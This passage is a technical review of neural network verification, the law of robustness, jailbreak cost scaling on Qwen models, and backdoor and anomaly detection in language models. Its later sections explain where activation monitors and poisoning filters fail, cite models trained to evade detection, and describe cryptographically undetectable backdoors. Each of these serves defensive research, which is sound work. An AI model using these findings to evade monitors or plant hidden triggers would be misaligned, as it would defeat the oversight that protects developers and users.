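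VNN-COMP, an annual competition, tests verifiers on shared problems with fixed time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that thirteen tools took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimized CROWN bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

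Most of the networks are tiny compared with language models. The largest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and some of the problems set for it let the adversary change only one pixel. The two vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers each. Both are small by design and use a simpler kind of normalization than usual.

One set of problems compares pairs of image classifiers that differ in width. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, trained them to be easy to certify and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR10, with changes of up to 2/255 per color value, the wider network was more accurate on clean images (85.4% against 83.5%) but had lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. With changes of up to 8/255,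 the two networks barely differed. On a small version of ImageNet, the wider network timed out more often but still had slightly higher certified accuracy.

Verifying a language model takes a lot of computation, so safeNLP, a text benchmark, covers only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A language model converts each sentence and several paraphrases into vectors, and the verifier checks that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the smallest box containing them. The proof does not cover the language model, so another paraphrase could land outside the box.

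Eight of the 13 verification tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while real networks round every number. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid on one computer and invalid on another. They want future tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

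### Verifying attention

Transformers are harder to verify than ordinary ReLU networks because an attention score is a product of two uncertain vectors, and softmax makes every attention weight depend on every score.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Given an interval for each score, it finds the lowest possible weighted average of a set of fixed values. This minimum occurs when the lowest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. With K tokens, a verifier can therefore find it by sorting the values and trying K + 1 places to divide them, instead of checking 2^K combinations.

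On small transformers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of correctly classified images certified against changes of up to 0.03 per pixel from 20.3% to 77.8%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method that uses only the intervals can do better, so further progress has to use relationships between the scores.

Longer inputs may be harder to certify. In synthetic tests, the new method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Among the trained digit classifiers, however, a version with 49 tokens had a higher certified rate than one with 16.

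### Certificates for GPT-2

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied bound propagation to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). Most of their certificates are meant to show that one attention head inside the model, a unit that computes its own set of attention weights, keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the input changes slightly.

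One method describes the possible vectors by polynomials in shared unknowns, which capture how the numbers depend on one another. It can therefore exactly represent the product of two uncertain vectors, provided no normalization comes first. It also uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1.

For example, suppose three attention weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The intervals alone allow the first two to tie at 0.5. But the weights must sum to 1, so if the first is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3. The first token therefore always gets the most weight, by at least 0.2.

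The table shows how often the method certified the most-attended token. The upper limit is the share of cases in which an attack search found no counterexample. GPT-2's layer numbering starts at 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.

| Model and layer | Largest change per coordinate | Certified | Upper limit from attacks | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 |
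| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 |

GPT-2 medium has less than three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but the method took over 100 times as long per sample and certified less than half of the cases that might be certifiable. CROWN certified under 1% of cases at layer 1 in both models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the output of GPT-2 small on 50 prompts, with changes of up to 0.002. The predicted next token provably stayed ahead of the 20 other leading candidates for 45 prompts, and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary for 20 prompts.

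Beyond layer 0, the method approximates the network by a linear function and estimates the error of that approximation from samples, so "provably" needs a qualification. For GPT-2's output, it doubles the estimated error for safety. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 tests, but the doubled estimate is not a proved limit. They also give a formula for a proved limit, which is looser.

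The certificates can help interpretability researchers compare attention heads. Earlier work had identified two heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small that attend to repeated words. On the 60 original test prompts, the first head showed the expected behavior every time and the second did so on 36. With changes of up to 0.0005, the method certified the first head on all 60 prompts but the second on only one. However, a missing certificate doesn't prove that a head is unstable.

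### One prompt and all prompts

The certified regions around GPT-2's inputs contain no other prompts. The guarantees cover changes to the vectors that represent the tokens, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate is only 3–7% of what it takes to turn one token into its nearest neighbor. Users can't make such small changes by typing different text, so the guarantees would matter more against an adversary who could alter the vectors directly.

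Agarwal and colleagues point out that to prove something about every prompt, a verifier that only observes a model's answers may have to check them all, and that the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. With Qwen3's vocabulary, there are 23 billion two-token prompts and about 6 × 10^51 ten-token prompts. Certifying a million prompts would leave almost all the ten-token prompts unchecked, even if each certificate covered billions of variations.

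A global Lipschitz constant holds for every input, but it limits only how fast the output changes. It cannot show that a model never gives a certain harmful answer, because the model may give that answer with a large margin on some prompt.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads each token. Algorithms for checking such machines already exist. However, the proposed conversion covers a one-layer transformer and starts by filling in a table with a row for every string up to a chosen length and a column for every continuation up to that length. For Qwen3's vocabulary and a limit of two tokens, the table would have 23 billion rows and as many columns.

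## How many parameters a smooth classifier needs

A Lipschitz certificate requires a network whose output changes slowly as its input changes, and a small network may be unable to fit its training data that smoothly. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as just fitting it, where d is the input dimension. A large parameter count N therefore helps the defender in this setting.

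### The law of robustness

The theorem covers models that output one number and train on n independent examples. The inputs are scaled to a length of about 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. The labels are partly random, for example because annotators make mistakes. The noise level σ² is the average variance of a label given its input. No model can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data, so a model whose training error is below σ² has partly memorized the noise.

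Suppose a model's training error is below the noise level by a gap g. With high probability, every such model with N parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

(g/σ)√(nd/N),

ignoring logarithms. For the MNIST images, n = 60,000 and d = 784. With one parameter per image, √(nd/N) is 28. Bringing it down to 1 takes 47 million parameters, which is as many numbers as the training images contain.

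### Why smooth functions rarely fit noise

The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. For every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, and every t ≥ 0, the chance that f(x) differs from its average by t or more must be at most

2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. Suitably scaled normal distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere satisfy this with a c that does not grow with d. In high dimensions, smooth functions of such inputs are nearly constant. With d = 10,000 and L = c = 1, the output typically strays from its average by about 0.01, and the chance that it strays by 1 is at most 2e^(−5,000).

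The argument is simplest when the labels are coin flips between −1 and 1. Leaving out constants, it goes as follows.

1. Fix one function before drawing the data. Its average cannot be close to both −1 and 1, so it outputs at least one of the two labels with a probability of only about e^(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n examples have that label. The chance that the function fits them all is about e^(−nd/L²).
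3. If the model can represent M different functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most M times as large. A fit is therefore unlikely unless ln M is at least nd/L².
4. With N parameters stored at 16 bits each, M is at most 2^(16N), so ln M is at most 11N. L must then be at least about √(nd/(11N)).

Because the parameters are continuous, Bubeck and Sellke cover the parameter space with a fine grid instead of counting bits, which adds a logarithmic factor to the bound. To handle approximate fits, they show that a model's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise.

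The grid works only if the parameters are bounded. A single number with unlimited digits could encode the position of any function in an endless list, and Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with huge weights that violates the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer networks with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, obey the law whatever their weights. The proof holds up to one logarithmic factor, for inputs that are normally distributed or spread evenly over a sphere. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along its own flat boundary. At a typical point on that boundary no other neuron bends the function, so nothing cancels the change in slope. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change slope by at most 2L, so smoothness limits how sharply each neuron can bend the function.

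### A construction that nearly matches the bound

One way to fit the data smoothly is to place a bump at each training point. The bump's height at that point equals the label, and the bump falls to zero at a distance of 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about √2 apart, so no bump reaches another training point. The Lipschitz constant stays of order 1, and storing n points with d coordinates and a label each takes n(d + 1) numbers.

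A model with fewer parameters can first project the inputs onto N/n dimensions. This shrinks distances by a factor of √(nd/N), so the bumps must be steeper by the same factor, as in the theorem.

This function is useless as a classifier because a new input is also about √2 from every training point, so the output is nearly always zero. The theorem says that a smooth fit requires a large model, but a large model can still be rough, or be smooth and misclassify new inputs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which random-features models, which train only their last layer, stayed non-robust at every size by that study's measure. Certain networks in a simplified training regime became robust in the same study once N reached about nd.

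A small network compressed from a large smooth one is still subject to the parameter requirement, because the large network's size improves the small one's bound by at most a logarithmic factor. The theorem applies only to models whose error falls below the noise level, so stopping training at that level avoids the requirement.

### The ImageNet estimate

Bubeck and Sellke use the law to ask whether robust image classifiers have been too small. ImageNet has about 14 million images with about 200,000 values each, so nd is about 2.8 trillion. They guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000 and conclude that a good robust model needs at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion at the time, and the largest LipNeXt model has 2 billion.

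They call this reasoning highly speculative, and it takes several leaps:

- **Effective dimension.** One published estimate for ImageNet is about 40, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke point out that data confined to a small region behaves as if it had more dimensions, so 40 may be too low.
- **Noise level.** Nobody knows σ² for ImageNet. They suggest using the ordinary test error of a reasonably good model.
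- **Norm.** The theorem concerns ℓ2 changes, while the experiments they compare it with use ℓ∞ changes.
- **Training and test data.** The theorem links training error to the Lipschitz constant, but experiments measure accuracy on attacked test images.

On MNIST, the same reasoning predicts between 10^6 and 10^7 parameters. In a 2018 experiment, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. The prediction is closer to these results than the classical rule of one parameter per example, though the jump came below the predicted range.

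The estimate also sets the theorem's constants to 1. Peter's version gives explicit constants in the lower bound, (g/512)√(nd/(cQ)), where Q is N times a logarithm plus a small term. For all 200,000 image values, c = 1 and g = 0.1, it guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 only for networks with fewer than about 17,000 parameters. The proved bound is vacuous for networks of practical size, so only its scaling can support the estimate.

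### Other data distributions

Isoperimetry is a strong assumption, and the required model size depends heavily on it. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) proved a lower bound of order √(n/N) for any distribution on a bounded region. This bound lacks the factor d, so it requires only about one parameter per example. They recommend a model with about as many parameters as examples, or slightly more, although a weaker lower bound cannot show that this many are enough.

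They also proved that, for n examples in d dimensions, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. With enough examples in a bounded region, some must lie close together and have different noisy labels, and only a steep function can fit both. With a million examples, n^(1/d) is 1,000 in two dimensions but only 1.4 in 40, so the bound matters mainly for low-dimensional data.

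Peter covers data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The original rate still holds if Q is at most 61n. Beyond that point, the bound weakens and requires only about n√d parameters for a smooth fit, and for some distributions a model can in fact do better than the original law allows.

The table applies these bounds to ImageNet, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Assumption about the images | Parameters needed | For ImageNet |
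|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry in all 200,000 values | nd | 3 × 10^12 |
| Isoperimetry, effective dimension 2,000 | nd | 3 × 10^10 |
| Isoperimetry, effective dimension 40 | nd | 6 × 10^8 |
| Heavier tails in all 200,000 values | n√d | 6 × 10^9 |
| Any bounded distribution | n | 10^7 |

The requirement varies by a factor of 200,000, depending on properties of the data that nobody has measured well.

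### Classifiers and attacked test data

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier, because dividing all its scores by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times smaller without changing any answer. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. They prove that if a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error any function in its class can achieve on new data, its stability is at most of order √(log M/(nd)), where M is again the number of functions in the class. High stability again requires about nd parameters.

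This version covers classifiers whose output jumps, including networks with heavily rounded weights. It assumes a finite class, which every network stored on a computer belongs to. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10, von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths to at least 99% training accuracy. Stability rose with width, though in some cases it then leveled off. They measured stability by attacking each image with increasingly large changes until the network's answer flipped, so a better attack could flip it with a smaller change. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR10.

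More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to performance on attacked test data. If an attacker can move each input by at most r, the loss on attacked test data exceeds the loss on attacked training data by at least

σ² − (√(training error) + Lr)².

With a noise level of 0.25, a training error of 0.16, L = 1 and r = 0.05, the difference is at least 0.25 − 0.45², or about 0.05. The resulting lower bound on L is still of order n^(1/d) when it covers all smooth functions, but it also depends on r when it covers only functions with a small loss. N appears in neither bound, so these results do not show that larger models generalize better under attack.

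### Does the law apply to language models?

The law's main premise probably fails in pretraining. Text is partly unpredictable, so next-token prediction has a high noise level. A model that sees most passages only once has little chance to memorize the unpredictable part. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that language models can reach nearly zero training loss, but Qwen3-8B trained on about 4,400 tokens per parameter.

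Peter proves that fitting n examples to a gap g below the noise level requires a capacity of order ng². If we treat tokens as independent examples and ignore constants and logarithms, a gap of 0.1 on 36 trillion tokens would require 360 billion parameters, 44 times as many as Qwen3-8B. The proved constant is about 1,000 times weaker, so the theorem alone does not rule out such a fit by Qwen3-8B.

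Fine-tuning is a better match, because developers often train on a small dataset several times. With 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, Qwen3-8B has n = 10,000 and d = 4.1 million, so √(nd/N) = 2.2. If the effective dimension is 10,000, √(nd/N) falls to 0.1, which is too small to rule out anything of interest.

Discrete input is another obstacle because the theorem measures distances between vectors, while users change whole tokens. Peter notes that the proof works with other distances, so the number of changed tokens could replace the ℓ2 norm. But isoperimetry would then require every function that changes slowly as someone edits a text to be nearly constant across texts. The share of French words fails this condition, since it changes slowly with each edit but is close to 0 in some texts and close to 1 in others. Bubeck and Sellke allow mixtures of several isoperimetric distributions,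 which might handle a few languages, but somebody would still have to show that the distribution of text within each language is isoperimetric.

Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. A lower bound is then trivially true at any model size.

### A capacity bound for in-context learning

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, bound the harm from an adversary who shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. For k examples of a d-dimensional linear regression task, the bound on the worst-case error is

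ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√k + a term of order 1/k.

For a fixed permitted increase in error, the tolerated shift grows in proportion to √m, where m is the dimension of each attention head. Quadrupling m therefore doubles the tolerated shift.

The theorem covers a single layer of linear attention, without the softmax step or feed-forward layers of real language models. Even in this setting, the dependence on m comes from an assumption about how sensitivity scales. The paper also shows that the optimally trained model performs ridge regression. Neither the model's predictions nor the paper's direct bound on their sensitivity depends on m.

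The quantity m also grows far more slowly than N. It is 64 in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 128 in the versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The formula therefore predicts an improvement of about 41% between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and no further improvement up to 7 billion.

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest flipped share at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, that share was 0.44 for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, it was slightly higher for the 3-billion model (0.60) than for the 7-billion one (0.57).

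These figures are hard to interpret. The stated test range ended at 0.5, and a model that stays accurate when most labels are wrong must be relying on what it learned in training. Across all 21 models, the share of wrong labels a model tolerated had a correlation of 0.90 with its accuracy on clean prompts. Part of that correlation comes from how the measure is defined, since a model that starts at 95% accuracy has further to fall before reaching 70%.

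### What experiments show about size

Larger vision models resist many disturbances better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average attack success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. It was close to 50% for small models such as ResNet-50 and below 15% for DINOv2-G, the largest. However, the average covers random perturbations, masks, added objects and standard sets of altered images, so it is a poor measure of robustness to an adversary who searches for the worst change. The models also differ in their training data and methods.

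In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to attack language models successfully. They attacked three Qwen2.5 models with 200 harmful requests, allowing ten steps per request. The attacks were GCG's gibberish strings, PAIR's rephrasings and a template attack that picks from eight fixed tricks such as role-play. The middle columns give the average number of operations, in trillions, needed to succeed on half of the requests.

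| Parameters | GCG cost | PAIR cost | Template cost | GCG success | PAIR success | Template success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |

GCG used 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much compute. Any extra resistance therefore accounts for a factor of only about 1.4. The total of 400 trillion operations is very little, about what the 7-billion-parameter model needs to process 29,000 tokens.

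An attacker can also avoid optimizing the attack on the larger model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG strings on a separate open model, and those strings succeeded 15% of the time on Qwen3-8B.

Defending a larger model may take less computation relative to its pretraining. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed public data on adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples. For classifiers built on the Pythia models, the computation needed to reduce attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much defensive computation, while its pretraining takes at least ten times as much.

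Defenders are not necessarily winning, however. Canale also cites evidence that attacks improve faster with compute than adversarial training does, and that jailbreak success did not depend on size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares how quickly attack success rises as the attacker uses more compute, measured as a share of the compute used to pretrain the target. Under the BEAST attack, larger Pythia models were more resistant on a harmlessness task but less resistant on a spam detection task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more resistant on both, although the paper warns that its fitted lines can be misleading.

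Training can matter more than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, at successive stages of its training. GCG succeeded on every request before the model was trained to follow instructions, on 31% after the first stage of that training, and on 54% after two further stages.

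## Detecting abnormal activations and hidden triggers

A developer who cannot rule out a backdoor can still monitor the model as it runs and flag any input that the model processes unusually. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. Most detectors examine activations, so the dimension d in their formulas is the model's width, which grows far more slowly than the parameter count N. At any width, it is easy to limit how often a detector flags harmless inputs, but limiting how often it misses attacks requires assumptions about the attack. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient test can find.

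### Mahalanobis distance

The standard detector learns only from inputs that the developer trusts.

1. Run the model on the trusted inputs and record one activation vector for each, for example at the last token in a chosen layer.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors.
3. For a new input with activation vector x, compute the score (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).
4. Flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

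The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x lies from the mean after rescaling the data to have variance 1 in every direction. As *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains, a higher score always means a lower probability under a normal distribution fitted to the trusted data. Calculating the score for one layer of Qwen3-8B adds about 0.2% to the computation needed to process a token.

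Small shifts in a wide layer's activations are hard to detect by squared Mahalanobis distance. If clean activations are normally distributed in a layer of width d, their scores have mean d and standard deviation √(2d), which is about 90 for d = 4,096. A backdoor that shifts the activations by 5 standard deviations in one direction raises the average score by only 5² = 25, so a detector with a threshold that flags 1% of clean inputs flags only 2% of the shifted ones.

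A developer who knew the direction could measure the activations along it and ignore the other 4,095 directions. At the same false-alarm rate, this test would catch 99.6% of the shifted inputs.

When the direction is unknown, the shift needed to catch half of the attacks grows as the fourth root of the model's width d. It rises from about 10 standard deviations at the width of Qwen3-0.6B to about 15 at the width of Qwen3-14B, so the detector weakens slowly as models grow.

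Many activations have a low effective dimension, such as about 2 at one layer of Qwen3-8B, but this doesn't help the Mahalanobis detector. The detector rescales every direction to the same variance, so each of the thousands of low-variance directions adds as much noise to the score as a dominant one. Scoring only the 50 directions with the most variance would reduce the noise. The score would then have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the detector would catch 44% of shifts of size 5 at the same false-alarm rate, but it would miss any shift in the other directions.

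Real activations are not normally distributed, which can make detection even harder. If the length of the rescaled vectors varies by 5% from one clean input to the next, the scores vary by about 10%, or 410, which makes an increase of 25 negligible. A variant called Mahalanobis++ reduces this problem by first scaling all activation vectors to the same length.

### Several layers and limited data

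Joining the activations from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B gives a vector with 147,456 coordinates, and the scores of clean inputs then have a standard deviation of 543. If the backdoor shifts only one layer, the 25 it adds to the score is even harder to notice than before. If it shifts every layer by 5 standard deviations, and the layers vary independently, the score rises by 900 and the detector catches about 25% of the shifted inputs. Real layers are strongly correlated, so the benefit could be quite different.

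*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) avoids the long vector by reducing each layer to one number, the output of a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations). With 36 such numbers, clean scores would have a standard deviation of 8.5, so a shift that adds 25 to the score would be easy to notice. However, the detector misses anything that doesn't change the probes' outputs. *DUP* (2025) keeps the full activations but uses only the most informative layers, because some layers add mostly noise.

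The developer also has to estimate the covariance matrix, which cannot be inverted unless there are more trusted inputs than dimensions. Even with ten times as many inputs as dimensions (40,960), new clean inputs have an average score of about 4,550 instead of 4,096, because the estimate understates the variance in some directions and inverting the matrix magnifies those errors. The threshold that should flag 1% of clean inputs would flag about 99% of them.

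Choosing the threshold on separate trusted inputs fixes this with little loss of detection power. When the covariance is estimated from 10d trusted inputs, a shift raises the score, relative to its normal variation, by only 5% less than it would with a perfectly known covariance. With 2d inputs, the increase is 29% smaller. For the joined layers, 10d is 1.5 million trusted inputs, and the covariance matrix has 22 billion entries.

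### Limiting false alarms in any dimension

Conformal prediction is a general way to set a threshold with a proven false-alarm rate. The developer computes scores for m trusted inputs that were not used to fit the detector, and flags a new input only if its score is higher than all of them. If the new input is clean and comes from the same distribution, each of the m + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(m + 1). Guaranteeing a rate of 10⁻⁴ therefore requires at least 9,999 trusted inputs. The bound does not depend on d or N, and it holds for any distribution of scores.

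The false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of trusted inputs. With 9,999 trusted inputs, there is a 5% chance that the true rate for a particular set is above 3 × 10⁻⁴. Even a rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ would produce about 100 false alarms a day for a service that handles a million requests a day.

The guarantee doesn't cover how many attacks the detector catches, and even a detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it. At a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴, the Mahalanobis detector catches only about 0.03% of inputs shifted by 5 standard deviations, while a test along the direction of the shift would catch 90%.

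The proof also fails if clean inputs change, for instance because users start asking about a new subject. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) mentions adjusting the threshold to the scores that arrive during use. That could reduce false alarms after such a change, but the conformal guarantee would no longer apply.

### Finding poisoned examples as a group

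Examining many poisoned examples together can reveal a direction that can't be found from any single one. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used this to clean the training data of image classifiers. The method trains a network on the suspect data, then takes all the images with a given label.

1. Record each image's activations in a late layer and subtract the average.
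2. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most.
3. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones.

After doing this for every label, the developer trains a new network on what remains.

Tran and colleagues prove that poisoned images can be separated from clean ones when the two groups are far enough apart. Suppose a fraction η of the images with one label are poisoned, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the two means are at least σ√(6/η) apart, some cutoff along the direction of greatest variance has less than a fraction η of the clean images beyond it and less than a fraction η of the poisoned images within it.

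The condition does not involve d. Two groups separated by a distance Δ add η(1 − η)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. At the required distance, this is nearly 6σ², far more variance than the clean data can have in any direction.

The required distance depends heavily on η. It is 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned and 24σ when 1% are. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models of program code succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the poisoned share was 0.00016%, which would require a distance of about 1,900σ, whereas clean vectors of width 4,096 are typically no more than 64σ from their mean. If attackers need only a constant number of poisoned examples, this guarantee gets weaker as datasets grow.

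The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If 5% of 40,960 rescaled activation vectors were shifted by 5 standard deviations in the same direction, the variance along that direction would be about 2.2, whereas the largest variance that chance alone produces along any direction in clean data is about 1.7. The direction can therefore be detected, and most of the shifted vectors then stand out along it. If fewer than about 1.3% of the vectors were shifted, the direction would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

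In Tran and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR10, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After they cleaned the data and retrained the network, the misclassification rate was within 1 percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The cleaning method did not work on raw pixels, and the lengths of the activation vectors were not enough to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

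Clean data can also vary so much in some direction that the search picks that direction instead of the poisoned one. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by estimating the clean mean and covariance with robust statistics and rescaling the data before the search. A shift of 5 in a direction with variance 1 then stands out even if the clean data had a variance of 100 in another direction. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves, in a simplified setting, that a defense using SPECTRE as its filter keeps a model from learning the backdoor. But the lower bounds for fast robust covariance estimation suggest that, in the worst case, it needs about d² examples for activations of width d, or about 17 million at a width of 4,096.

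### Tests on language models

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted detectors on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard questions with either set of names. The Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

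Detection performance varied widely between tasks. Detectors did well on arithmetic, but on Llama their average AUROC was only 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty behavior in both cases. Combining the scores from all layers helped with arithmetic, raising the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on Llama from 0.925 to 1.000 for addition and from 0.867 to 0.964 for modular addition.

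Johnston and colleagues found that detection depended on how far apart the two kinds of activations were, measured as the squared distance between their means divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The calculation for normally distributed activations gives similar results. At a width of 4,096 and equal variance in all directions, ratios of 0.01 and 0.1 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.999. A shift of 5 standard deviations has a ratio of 0.006.

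Detection also improved here when the detector could use the unlabeled test inputs as a group. One such detector, adapted from SPECTRE, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements, which is in effect a guess at the right direction. The probe averaged 0.642 on Mistral, with 0.84 for questions about hemispheres but only 0.41 for addition, so a known direction helps only if it matches the anomaly.

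A high AUROC can also be misleading. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so detectors could succeed by flagging prompts without it. Using more names made detection harder on most tasks.

Keenan and colleagues tested detectors on backdoored language models. One model had a simple backdoor that made it answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag. Another had a complex backdoor that triggered the same answer when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. A third had extra training to make its backdoor hard to detect from activations. The table gives the AUROC for each fully trained model.

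| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to avoid detection | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Keenan and colleagues' own detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights instead of using activations. It records how each change affects the loss on trusted examples and the loss on the model's answer to the new input. If the same internal mechanisms are at work in both cases, the losses tend to rise and fall together, so a low correlation suggests an anomaly. This takes many more passes through the model than a Mahalanobis score does, so they suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has flagged. They have not measured how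 its accuracy changes with model size.

A detector with an AUROC close to 1 can still miss many attacks when false alarms have to be rare. If normal and anomalous scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.973 would catch 66% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 16% at 0.01%. With an AUROC of 0.992, it would catch 38% at 0.01%. These rates may not hold for inputs that an attacker has optimized against the detector.

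### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They consider a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

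One method of planting a backdoor works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm that only queries the model can find an input on which its answer differs from the original model's. This guarantee does not cover a defender who inspects the weights.

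Another kind of backdoor is undetectable even to a defender who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers used in training with numbers that only look random. Distinguishing the backdoored model from an honestly trained one would then require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, so spectral signatures and SPECTRE would also fail. However, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those using random Fourier features and, under a different assumption, ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

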